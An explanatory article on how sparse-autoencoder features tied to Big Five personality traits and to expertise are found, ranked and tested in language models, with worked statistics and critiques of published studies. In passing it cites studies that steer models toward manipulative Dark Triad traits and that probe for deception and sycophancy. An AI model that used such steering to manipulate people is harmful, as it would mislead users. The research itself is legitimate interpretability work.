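# Sparse features linked to personality and expertise in language models: how they are found, named and tested

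## What is a sparse feature, and what would it mean for one to represent a trait or an expertise?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. To make each prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is called a sparse feature. Some features are active on mentions of a famous bridge, others on apostrophes. Several recent studies report features that track personality traits such as extraversion, or fields of expertise such as finance. How to interpret these findings depends on how features come about, and on what "personality" and "expertise"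 mean in a system trained on text that reflects the personalities and expertise of many people.

### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a starting list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes the two parts of a layer. Self-attention compares a token's list with those of the surrounding tokens and mixes in information from the ones that match best. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately by expanding it, applying a non-linear function and shrinking the result back to the original length. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into probabilities for the next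 token.

An activation is the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, so a passage of a hundred tokens produces about 13 million numbers across all layers. Self-attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at a full stop can hold a good deal of information about the sentence it ends.

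### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model in which one neuron, a single number inside the MLP, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Reading single numbers is even less promising in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point. One could mix the coordinates together, undo the mixing in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.

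Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own coordinate. ("Feature" here means a property that the network itself represents. An SAE's features are estimates of these and can be wrong.) To show that superposition can occur, they trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

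When features are packed like the corners of a pentagon, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can cut off these small readings with a threshold, which works as long as few features are present at once. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so packing is much easier in large spaces. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Rare features suit this arrangement best. Frequent ones may need directions with less interference, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

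Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This happens because a neuron that fires in several situations can reduce prediction loss more than one that fires in a single situation. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and there are four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

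### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE searches for the directions that superposition hides. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation *x* from a handful of features. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set out the basic design. An encoder computes a strength for every feature:

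f(x) = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights and b_enc a list of learned offsets. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and it forms one column of the decoder's weight matrix. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss. In the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used in one of the early applications to language models, the loss is

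L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared distance between *x* and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the feature strengths is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than input numbers could simply copy its input to its output, and its features would reveal nothing. Each of the smaller SAEs of He and colleagues has 4,096 inputs, 32,768 features and 4,096 outputs. Training uses no labels. A researcher searches for features that fit extraversion or finance only after training is finished.

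As a toy example of the penalty's effect, suppose activations have just two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Two ways to reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly are 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) and 5·(0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so training pushes the SAE towards the single feature. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using long directions and tiny strengths.

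Even this small example shows two side effects. The first is shrinkage: a strength of 4.5 instead of 5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a total of 4.75, which is less than the exact answer's 5. The second is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a trait. The features for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are now inactive, although the activation extends 3 units along one direction and 4 along the other. If (1, 0) stood for finance and (0.6, 0.8) for quarterly reports, the finance feature would be zero on a quarterly report. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues use the term absorption for a specialised feature that also carries a broader property. Splitting is the related case in which one concept is spread over several features. Because of both, they warn against treating an inactive feature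 as a sign that the information is absent.

Later designs deal with shrinkage by choosing features differently. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any feature whose strength falls below a threshold. He and colleagues train with TopK and switch to a threshold afterwards, so K features are active on average, but a complicated token can have more.

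Early work mostly tested whether the method would scale. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

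By late 2026, doubts about SAEs have shifted from whether they scale to whether they find the right features. An SAE can rebuild activations well and still find the wrong ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K set to 20 but only 23.4% with K set to 50. Real language models have no list of true features to check against. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a supervised classifier when the property of interest is known beforehand, and using an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features would help discovery. Researchers name properties such as extraversion and finance beforehand, so this advice favours starting with a classifier in studies of personality and expertise.

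### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property. A linear probe computes w·h + b for an activation *h*, with learned weights *w* and offset *b*, and might predict "extraverted" when the result is positive. A difference-in-means direction is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on a contrasting set, and it requires no training. Success with either method shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

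Steering changes the activations while the model generates text:

h' = h + s·d

The direction *d* can come from an SAE feature or from a difference in means, and *s* sets the size of the push. In the toy case, steering (3, 4) along (0.6, 0.8) with *s* = 2 gives (4.2, 5.6). In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, a study of personality features, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) set *s* to a multiple of the feature's highest recorded strength, which keeps the push in proportion to the feature's usual range.

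Ablation tests what changes when a feature's contribution is removed, h' = h − fᵢ(h)·dᵢ. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the score of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect from words like "let's". The toy case shows how ablation can mislead. Removing the (0.6, 0.8) feature takes (3, 4) to (0, 0), while removing the (1, 0) feature does nothing because its strength was already zero. An ablation should also subtract from the original activation, not from the SAE's reconstruction. Otherwise, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, the damage from imperfect reconstruction is mixed with the effect of the feature. Steering and ablation both need further controls before they support a claim about causes.

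### The Big Five

Most of the personality studies take their traits from the Big Five, psychology's best-established scheme. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) describes the five traits roughly as follows: openness is curiosity, creativity and a taste for novelty; conscientiousness is self-discipline, planning and respect for rules; extraversion is sociability and energy; agreeableness is cooperation and compassion; and neuroticism is anxiety and emotional instability. Each trait is a scale, so introversion is low extraversion. The NEO-PI-R, a standard personality inventory, divides each trait into six facets; those of neuroticism include anxiety, angry hostility and impulsiveness.

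A trait is a tendency that holds across situations. An agreeable person may comfort a friend and accept a compromise at work, using entirely different words each time. A feature that represents agreeableness should therefore respond to both acts. If it responds only to the vocabulary of comforting, it tracks a surface cue, which often accompanies the trait but is not the trait itself.

### What a personality feature might track

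Zhang and colleagues use pairs of sentences about the same situation to search for features. In one pair, about a karaoke night, the outgoing speaker energises the room and gets others to join in, while the reserved one watches and sings a few songs at leisure. If a feature is active on the outgoing version and inactive on the reserved one, there are at least three things that could explain the difference.

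The feature may be a trait-word feature, which responds to lively words such as "energize" and "upbeat" wherever they occur, even in a soft drink advertisement. It may instead be a described-person feature, which represents that the person in the text is outgoing. In that case it should also be active on "she was always the last to leave a party", and should stay active while the model summarises that person's life in a flat, dry tone. Or it may be a displayed-trait feature, which is active when the model's own replies are outgoing, even if the topic is tax law. Only a displayed-trait feature concerns anything one could call the model's personality.

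The published activations are consistent with all three possibilities. The agreeableness feature of Zhang and colleagues often peaks on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", as a trait-word feature would. Their conscientiousness feature peaks mainly on full stops, which could mean that it sums up the preceding sentence or that it reacts to something about the sentence's form. The researchers also rewrote all the sentences with different vocabulary and syntax. Before the rewrite, the conscientiousness feature was active on 347 of 500 high-trait sentences and 31 of 500 low-trait ones. Afterwards the counts were 349 and 20, so exact wording can hardly explain the difference between high and low. For neuroticism, that difference shrank from 274 sentences to 151, which suggests that wording accounted for a fair part of the original gap. A paraphrase test of this kind can provide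 evidence against a trait-word feature, but it cannot show whether a feature represents a trait of a described person or of the model itself.

Writing the sentences in the first person does not separate them either. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that when a user or an assistant describes itself in a conversation, the models tested represent the traits mostly the same way as a third party's, so they may represent an "I" in the input as just another character.

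Some evidence suggests that the model's own voice differs from the people it writes about. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features of Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT when it acted as the default assistant, played an assigned role, and wrote a story with characters. At the three layers they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the assigned roles but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The story counts are low partly because the researchers had already discarded features that were about equally common in every setting, but the assigned roles went through the same filter and shared far more features with the assistant. The result need not conflict with *Slot Machines*, which concerns traits in descriptions, because Danilov and colleagues looked at pronouns and at the boundary between turns, where the model is about to speak.

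Templeton and colleagues made a similar distinction early on between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. When people asked Claude about itself, features for consciousness and for AI as a danger to humans could become active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions that this implies neither consciousness nor malicious goals. Similarly, an active extraversion feature does not imply that the model is extraverted. Even successful steering leaves some doubt about whether a feature represents a trait, because strongly amplifying a feature for trait words may fill the output with warm vocabulary that a judge then scores as agreeable.

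### What an expertise feature might track

"Expertise" is even more ambiguous. For example, a beginner might ask about a heart drug, and a chatbot instructed to play a cardiologist might give a wrong answer.

| Kind of feature | What it tracks | In this exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-matter feature | The text is about a field | Active |
| Expert-role feature | The model speaks as a specialist | Active |
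| User-level feature | The user knows the field well | Inactive |
| Ability feature | The model can answer correctly | Inactive |

The brain-sciences feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet clearly represents subject matter. It is active on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, which need not involve an expert. In one of its top examples, somebody asks whether to study the subject.

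The nearest example for the expert role comes from Danilov and colleagues, who included an English teacher among the roles they assigned. They describe features for concepts such as teaching, and steering with these features brings related objects and attributes into the text. This can make a model mention classrooms without making it any better at grammar.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measures the user's level of expertise. Its direction is the average activation on sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" minus the average on sentences from self-declared beginners. The expertise score of a new text is the projection of its last token's activation onto that direction. The sentences name no profession or field, which keeps subject matter out of the measure.

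Ability is the hardest of the four to establish. *ExpertSteer* (2025) takes steering directions from a specialised model, applies them to a general one and measures expertise by benchmark scores. On FPB, a test of sentiment in financial news, the general model scored 76.23 without steering and 78.40 with it. The specialised model that supplied the direction scored 64.34. The paper counts this as a successful transfer of expertise. The gain may well be real, but it is odd to call it expertise when it came from a model about twelve points worse at the task. A change in how the general model formats or hedges its answers could also raise the score.

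Style can also be mistaken for any of the four. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) builds an "expertise" direction from answers in the style of a professor minus answers in the style of a high-school student. Both sets of answers are correct, so the contrast contains no difference in ability. A polished wrong answer may well score higher on such a direction than a clumsily written correct one.

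## How are candidate features found?

A set of SAEs covering all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32,768 features per layer, has about a million features. That is too many to read through, so studies of personality and expertise start with a shortlist. To make one, researchers can search the feature labels for a keyword, compare how features respond to contrasting texts, or compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The shortlist limits the rest of the study because features left off it are never tested.

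### Keywords and word lists

Public databases of SAE features give each feature a label, a short description that a language model usually writes. The quickest way to get a shortlist is to search for a trait by name and take the top results. Berg and Lulla (2026) did this in *Exploitation Without Deception* for the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They searched the features of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for "Machiavellian", "narcissistic" and "threats". The top three results had the labels "Threats", "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

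They also chose three features by contrastive selection, whose labels concern manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. The two lists shared no features and had different effects when used for steering. This is not very surprising, because most text containing the word "narcissistic" is about narcissism, and narcissists rarely mention it in their own emails. A keyword search therefore tends to find features that represent a subject, and it can only find those with accurate labels. But it needs no new data, so it is a reasonable first step.

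A related method starts from words in the text instead of words in the label. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features of reasoning. They collected words that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often than ordinary worked solutions do, and kept ten that suggest reasoning, like "perhaps" and "alternatively". A feature's score is its share of all feature activity near these words, minus its share everywhere else, with a penalty if it responds to only a few of the ten. The researchers listed the 200 highest-scoring features, the top 0.3% of 65,536, and kept 46 after reading examples. A similar word list for extraversion might contain "party" and "friends". Because the method rewards features for responding to particular words, it cannot show that they respond to anything more.

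### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of texts, and it can change a model's manner as well as its knowledge. To find which features changed, researchers can run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, encode both sets of activations with the same SAE, and rank the features by how much their average strength rose. Researchers don't have to define a trait first, so this method can find features nobody thought to look for.

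Comparing features before and after fine-tuning is difficult because fine-tuning changes many things at once. A model trained on legal advice may write longer answers, use more headings and hedge more, and features for all of these will become more active along with any feature for legal expertise. An SAE trained on the original model may also have no feature for something the fine-tuned model learned. Galichin and colleagues use such a comparison to check a list of reasoning features they already had, and report that these features are absent from the base model.

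### Matched pairs

Contrastive selection compares texts that show a trait with texts that do not. Its success depends heavily on how similar the texts are in other respects. The pipeline in Zhang and colleagues' *Mechanistic Knobs* is a careful example.

The scenarios draw on 100 categories of everyday situation from a psychological dataset. The language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking proposed which Big Five traits each situation could bring out. Three experts then independently picked the facet that each situation showed best, and a situation was kept if at least two of them agreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.60 for agreeableness to 0.93 for openness. Qwen then wrote the scenarios, each with a high-trait and a low-trait reaction. In one conscientiousness pair, the boss needs a project by the end of the day, and one speaker organises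 the work to meet the deadline while the other procrastinates.

The result was 500 pairs per trait, spread evenly over the trait's six facets. The spread matters because extraversion pairs that were all about parties would produce a shortlist of party features. When the pairs also cover warmth, assertiveness and excitement-seeking, a feature has to respond to a broader range of content to score highly.

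Both sentences in a pair open with the same description of the situation. Self-attention in these models only carries information forward, so the activations on this shared opening are identical in both. Any difference in activations between the two sentences must come from the reaction.

In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) used looser contrasts. They had a model write 12,000 Facebook-style status updates at different trait levels on a nine-point scale, then compared levels 1–3 with levels 7–9. One high-conscientiousness update is about a book on time management, and a low-conscientiousness one is about a broken diet. Features for books and food alone could separate these two. Some differences in topic average out over thousands of updates, but if conscientious updates are more often about work, a feature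 for work will reach the shortlist.

Berg and Lulla gave the model 140 questionnaire items twice, once with instructions to be manipulative and entitled and once with instructions to be honest and kind, and compared feature activations on its replies. Short answers such as "I strongly agree" gave no useful signal, so they asked for two or three sentences. This is a better way to look for displayed-trait features than the method of Zhang and colleagues, because the model displays the trait itself instead of reading sentences written for it. However, the instructions could also activate features for playing a villain.

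### From many tokens to one number

A sentence of 30 tokens yields 30 strengths per feature. To compare sentences, researchers pool these into one number. If fᵢ(x, t) is the strength of feature *i* on token *t* of text *x*, which has *T* tokens, the usual choices are:

- maximum: aᵢ(x) = maxₜ fᵢ(x, t)
- mean: aᵢ(x) = (1/T)·Σₜ fᵢ(x, t)
- last token: aᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x, T)

If a feature has strengths 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 on one five-token text and 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 on another, maximum pooling gives the first text the higher score (9 against 3), while mean pooling (1.8 against 3) and last-token pooling (0 against 3) give the second text the higher score. Maximum pooling suits a feature that responds to one informative word, and mean pooling suits one that stays active throughout the text. Last-token pooling relies on the model having gathered the relevant information by the end of the text.

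No single pooling method has worked best across experiments on other tasks. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content. *Follow the Features* (2026) reports that the last token worked slightly better than the mean for choosing training data. In document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) got slightly better results from adding up the strengths than from taking the maximum, probably because the maximum discards repeated weaker activity. *PoolBench* (2026) lists 19 pooling strategies, including one that averages only over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A shortlist of features for a trait is therefore more convincing if it holds up under different pooling methods.

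Zhang and colleagues take a feature's maximum activation in each sentence and check only whether it is above zero. This could exclude some good features. For example, if an extraversion feature is already active on the shared words about a karaoke night with friends, it counts as active in both sentences, even if it is five times as strong on the outgoing reaction.

Differences in text length can create the opposite error. A feature that is active on a random 2% of tokens, unrelated to any trait, will be active somewhere in 33% of 20-token texts and 55% of 40-token texts. With 500 texts in each group, if the high-trait texts had 40 tokens and the low-trait texts had 20, the feature would be active in about 111 more high-trait texts. Pairing texts of similar length or cutting all texts to the same number of tokens avoids this.

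### Ranking the features

With one number per text, the features can be ranked. The difference in firing frequency compares how often a feature is active at all:

Δfreqᵢ = |P(aᵢ > 0 | high) − P(aᵢ > 0 | low)|

The difference in mean compares average strength:

Δmeanᵢ = āᵢ(high) − āᵢ(low)

Cohen's *d* divides that difference by the typical spread within each group:

dᵢ = Δmeanᵢ / sᵢ, where sᵢ² = [(n_H − 1)·s_H² + (n_L − 1)·s_L²] / (n_H + n_L − 2)

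Here n_H and n_L are the numbers of high-trait and low-trait texts, and s_H and s_L are the standard deviations of the feature's strength in each group. Three invented features show how much the choice of formula can matter:

| Feature | High-trait texts | Low-trait texts | Δfreq | Δmean | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common but weak | Strength 1 in 90% | Strength 1 in 20% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.98 |
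| Rare but strong | Strength 10 in 30% | Strength 10 in 10% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| Always active | Mean 5, spread 0.4 | Mean 4, spread 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Each formula puts a different feature at the top. Firing frequency misses the always-active feature completely, although its strength separates the two groups best.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked features using maximum pooling and Cohen's *d*, and kept the top 100. They got similar results with two other measures, so the choice of formula may make little difference in practice. However, the usefulness of a high *d* still depends on which texts are compared. Their non-reasoning texts were ordinary web pages, and many of the selected features responded to a few words typical of the reasoning texts.

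Zhang and colleagues rank features by firing frequency and apply two thresholds. A feature must be active on at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other, out of 500 each, and on at least 20% of the sentences of one kind. Any feature that passes the first threshold is active on at least 80 sentences (16%) of one kind, so the second threshold removes few others, only those whose higher count is between 80 and 99.

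### Averaging before or after encoding

Zhang and colleagues encode each token and then summarise the results, whereas Courtis and Hu average before encoding. Courtis and Hu take the activation at the last token of each high-trait text, average these activations across the texts, and pass the average through the SAE. They do the same for the low-trait texts, then rank the features by the absolute difference between the two results.

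Encoding the average activation is a shortcut that can change the shortlist. Suppose a feature's weighted sum, before the encoder applies ReLU, is +2 on one text and −2 on another. The average is 0, so encoding it gives a strength of 0, even though the feature was active on the first text. Encoding each text first gives strengths of 2 and 0, which average to 1.

With ReLU, a feature's value in the encoded average can never exceed the average of its encoded values. The loss is greatest for features that respond to only part of a trait. If a feature's weighted sum is +4 on 30% of the high-trait texts and −3 on the rest, the average is −0.9 and ReLU sets the feature to zero, even if it is never active on a low-trait text. A feature for angry hostility, a facet of neuroticism, could easily behave like this.

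An average of many activations may also look unlike anything in the SAE's training data. The problem is worse when researchers subtract first and encode the difference. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tried this with a difference vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The SAE gave nearly the same features for that vector as for a vector of zeros, because the difference vector was so short that the encoder's fixed offsets outweighed it. Researchers can also train an SAE on averages, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does with averages over stretches of text, so that the input at least matches the training data.

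### Filtering by generated text

A feature can be much more active on high-trait text than on low-trait text and still have little effect on what the model writes. *Mechanistic Knobs* describes a conscientiousness feature in layer 23 that was active on 88.4% of the high-trait sentences and 9.6% of the low-trait ones, but steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. The feature the researchers eventually chose had a smaller gap, with activity on 69% and 6%.

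For this reason, Zhang and colleagues add a filter. They steer the model with each candidate at several strengths while it answers open questions, such as how it would behave if someone needed help. There are 30 questions, one per facet, and they test each candidate on the six for its trait. They then use Qwen to judge whether the answers stay coherent and move from one pole of the trait towards the other.

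To check Qwen's judgements, three psychologists assessed the same 723 candidates and settled their disagreements by discussion. Qwen kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The paper emphasises that Qwen found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but it is just as important that they rejected 64% of the features Qwen kept (183 of 286). In the final workflow, a psychologist therefore reviews Qwen's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three.

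The pass mark is also lenient. *From Representations to Behaviors*, a later account by Zhang and colleagues, says a candidate needs a positive verdict on only one of six questions. If a judge wrongly approved a useless feature 10% of the time on each question, and the errors were independent, the feature would have about a 47% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁶).

Generating and judging text for hundreds of candidates is slow. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, propose ranking features by their estimated effect on the output instead. The estimate uses the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the feature's activation, and requires one extra pass through the model per prompt. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activity-based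 method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient-based estimates were close to both results.

Each of their tasks has one correct answer, such as a language or a capital city. To use the method for extraversion, a researcher would first have to define a score, perhaps the probability of an outgoing reply minus the probability of a reserved one.

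### False hits

Even with good pairs and a sensible formula, testing thousands of features produces false hits. At the 1% significance level, a feature unrelated to the trait has a 1% chance of passing. With 32,768 features, about 328 will pass even if none is related to the trait. If 100 features are related and all of them pass, about 427 will pass in total, and more than three quarters of those will be false hits. Across all 32 layers, the expected number of false hits is about 10,500.

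A fixed-length shortlist doesn't reveal whether its features scored high by chance. Keeping the top 100 features by Cohen's *d* yields 100 features even if the "high" and "low" labels were assigned at random. Shuffling the labels is therefore a useful check, since it shows how high the best scores get by chance.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of features tested. For 32,768 features, a 1% level becomes about 3 in 10 million per feature. The threshold used by Zhang and colleagues, a gap of 80 in 500, is roughly this strict. If all their sentences were independent, such a gap would be at least five standard errors, and chance would produce fewer than one among a million features.

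But the sentences are not independent. Qwen found only 19 situations suitable for openness, so the 500 openness pairs include at least 26 per situation on average. Reactions to the same situation tend to be similar, so a feature could pass the threshold because of unusual vocabulary in a few situations. In this dataset, that is a bigger concern than chance.

A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits on the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with each other as the originals but no connection of their own to the label. A classifier receives both, and a feature stays on the list only if it is more useful than its copy by a sufficient margin. The method selected 129 of 512 features in a small model as related to whether a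 film review is positive. With a target rate of 10%, about 13 of these should be false.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but this conclusion is too strong. When two features carry the same information, the classifier may use only one, and the other then fails the test even though it is related to sentiment. The guarantee also assumes that feature strengths roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it left out rare ones.

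### Held-out texts and paraphrases

A more direct remedy is to choose features on one set of texts and test them on another. If 328 false hits are tested again at the 1% level on new texts, only about three should pass. The second set also gives a fairer estimate of a feature's strength, because features selected for the highest scores among many owe part of those scores to luck. Guo and colleagues chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

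When a candidate personality feature is tested on new texts, it makes more sense to hold out whole situations than individual sentences. If sentences about a karaoke night were split between the original and new texts, a feature for karaoke would pass both tests. The filter of Zhang and colleagues does not hold out situations, since its questions come from the same situation categories as the pairs.

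Berg and Lulla repeated their search with 15 hand-written scenarios in place of the questionnaire items. Two of the top five features matched, including the manipulation feature, which came first both times. They regard this as confirmation that the method is robust. Two matches among so many features are very unlikely to be luck, so there is probably a real association. However, the other three features changed with the texts, so the shortlist is not very stable.

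Paraphrasing tests something narrower, namely whether a feature depends on exact wording. The rewritten sentences of Zhang and colleagues, which left the conscientiousness feature almost unaffected and weakened the neuroticism one, covered all five traits:

| Trait | Original: high / low | Difference | Paraphrased: high / low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
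| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |

All five features stay above the threshold of 80 sentences, and those for agreeableness and extraversion hardly change. The difference shrinks most for neuroticism, then for openness, where it falls by 28% and ends only 15 sentences above the threshold.

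The test is weaker than it may seem because a paraphrase often replaces one trait word with another. In a published example, an agreeable speaker offers "warm, empathetic support" to a friend after a break-up, and the paraphrase changes this to "gentle, understanding encouragement". A feature that responds to any kind-sounding words would be active on both. A harder test would describe the same kindness without such words, for instance by having the speaker cancel a trip and bring the friend dinner.

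## Do probes and averaged directions work better than sparse features?

A researcher who already has texts labelled as extraverted or not can use a probe or a difference in means to find a direction for extraversion, without searching an SAE's features. In tests that compare them, these simple methods have mostly beaten single sparse features. But the tests measure different things, and a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at steering.

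### How a probe learns its direction

To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model and pool each text's activations at one layer into a single list of numbers *h*. The probe turns *h* into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make −ln p small on the extraverted texts and −ln(1 − p) small on the others. A common measure of success is AUROC, the probability that w·h + b is higher for a randomly chosen extraverted text than for a randomly chosen one of the others. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

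A probe and a difference in means can give different directions for the same texts. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a text's formality *n* affects both. Extraverted texts have the activation (1 + *n*, *n*) and other texts have (*n*, *n*). If both groups are equally formal on average, the difference in means is (1, 0). Along this direction, extraverted texts score 1 + *n* and other texts score *n*, so the two groups' scores overlap when formality varies a lot. A probe can learn (1, −1), which cancels the formality and scores every extraverted text 1 and every other text 0. This direction detects extraversion better, but steering along it also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to extraversion.

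Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes with differences in means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, probes were better for detection and differences in means were better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), partly because of the data. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection.

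### What high accuracy shows

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one memorised a great deal.

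High selectivity seems to be weaker evidence for personality than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests when it treats selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. A probe that responds to the word "party" would be highly selective, because it would do well on real extraversion labels and badly on random ones, but it would still be tracking a surface cue.

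A control is more informative if it tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions in the chain, so a probe could predict success from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could test a trait probe the same way, by shuffling the high and low labels among texts on the same topic. A probe that detects only the topic would do equally well on real and shuffled labels.

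Testing probes on topics left out of their training data is another way to check for the same weakness. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency performed 37.9% worse on collections of texts they had not been trained on, apparently because they relied on topic and language. An extraversion probe trained on texts about parties and team sports should likewise be tested on texts about an unrelated topic, such as tax returns.

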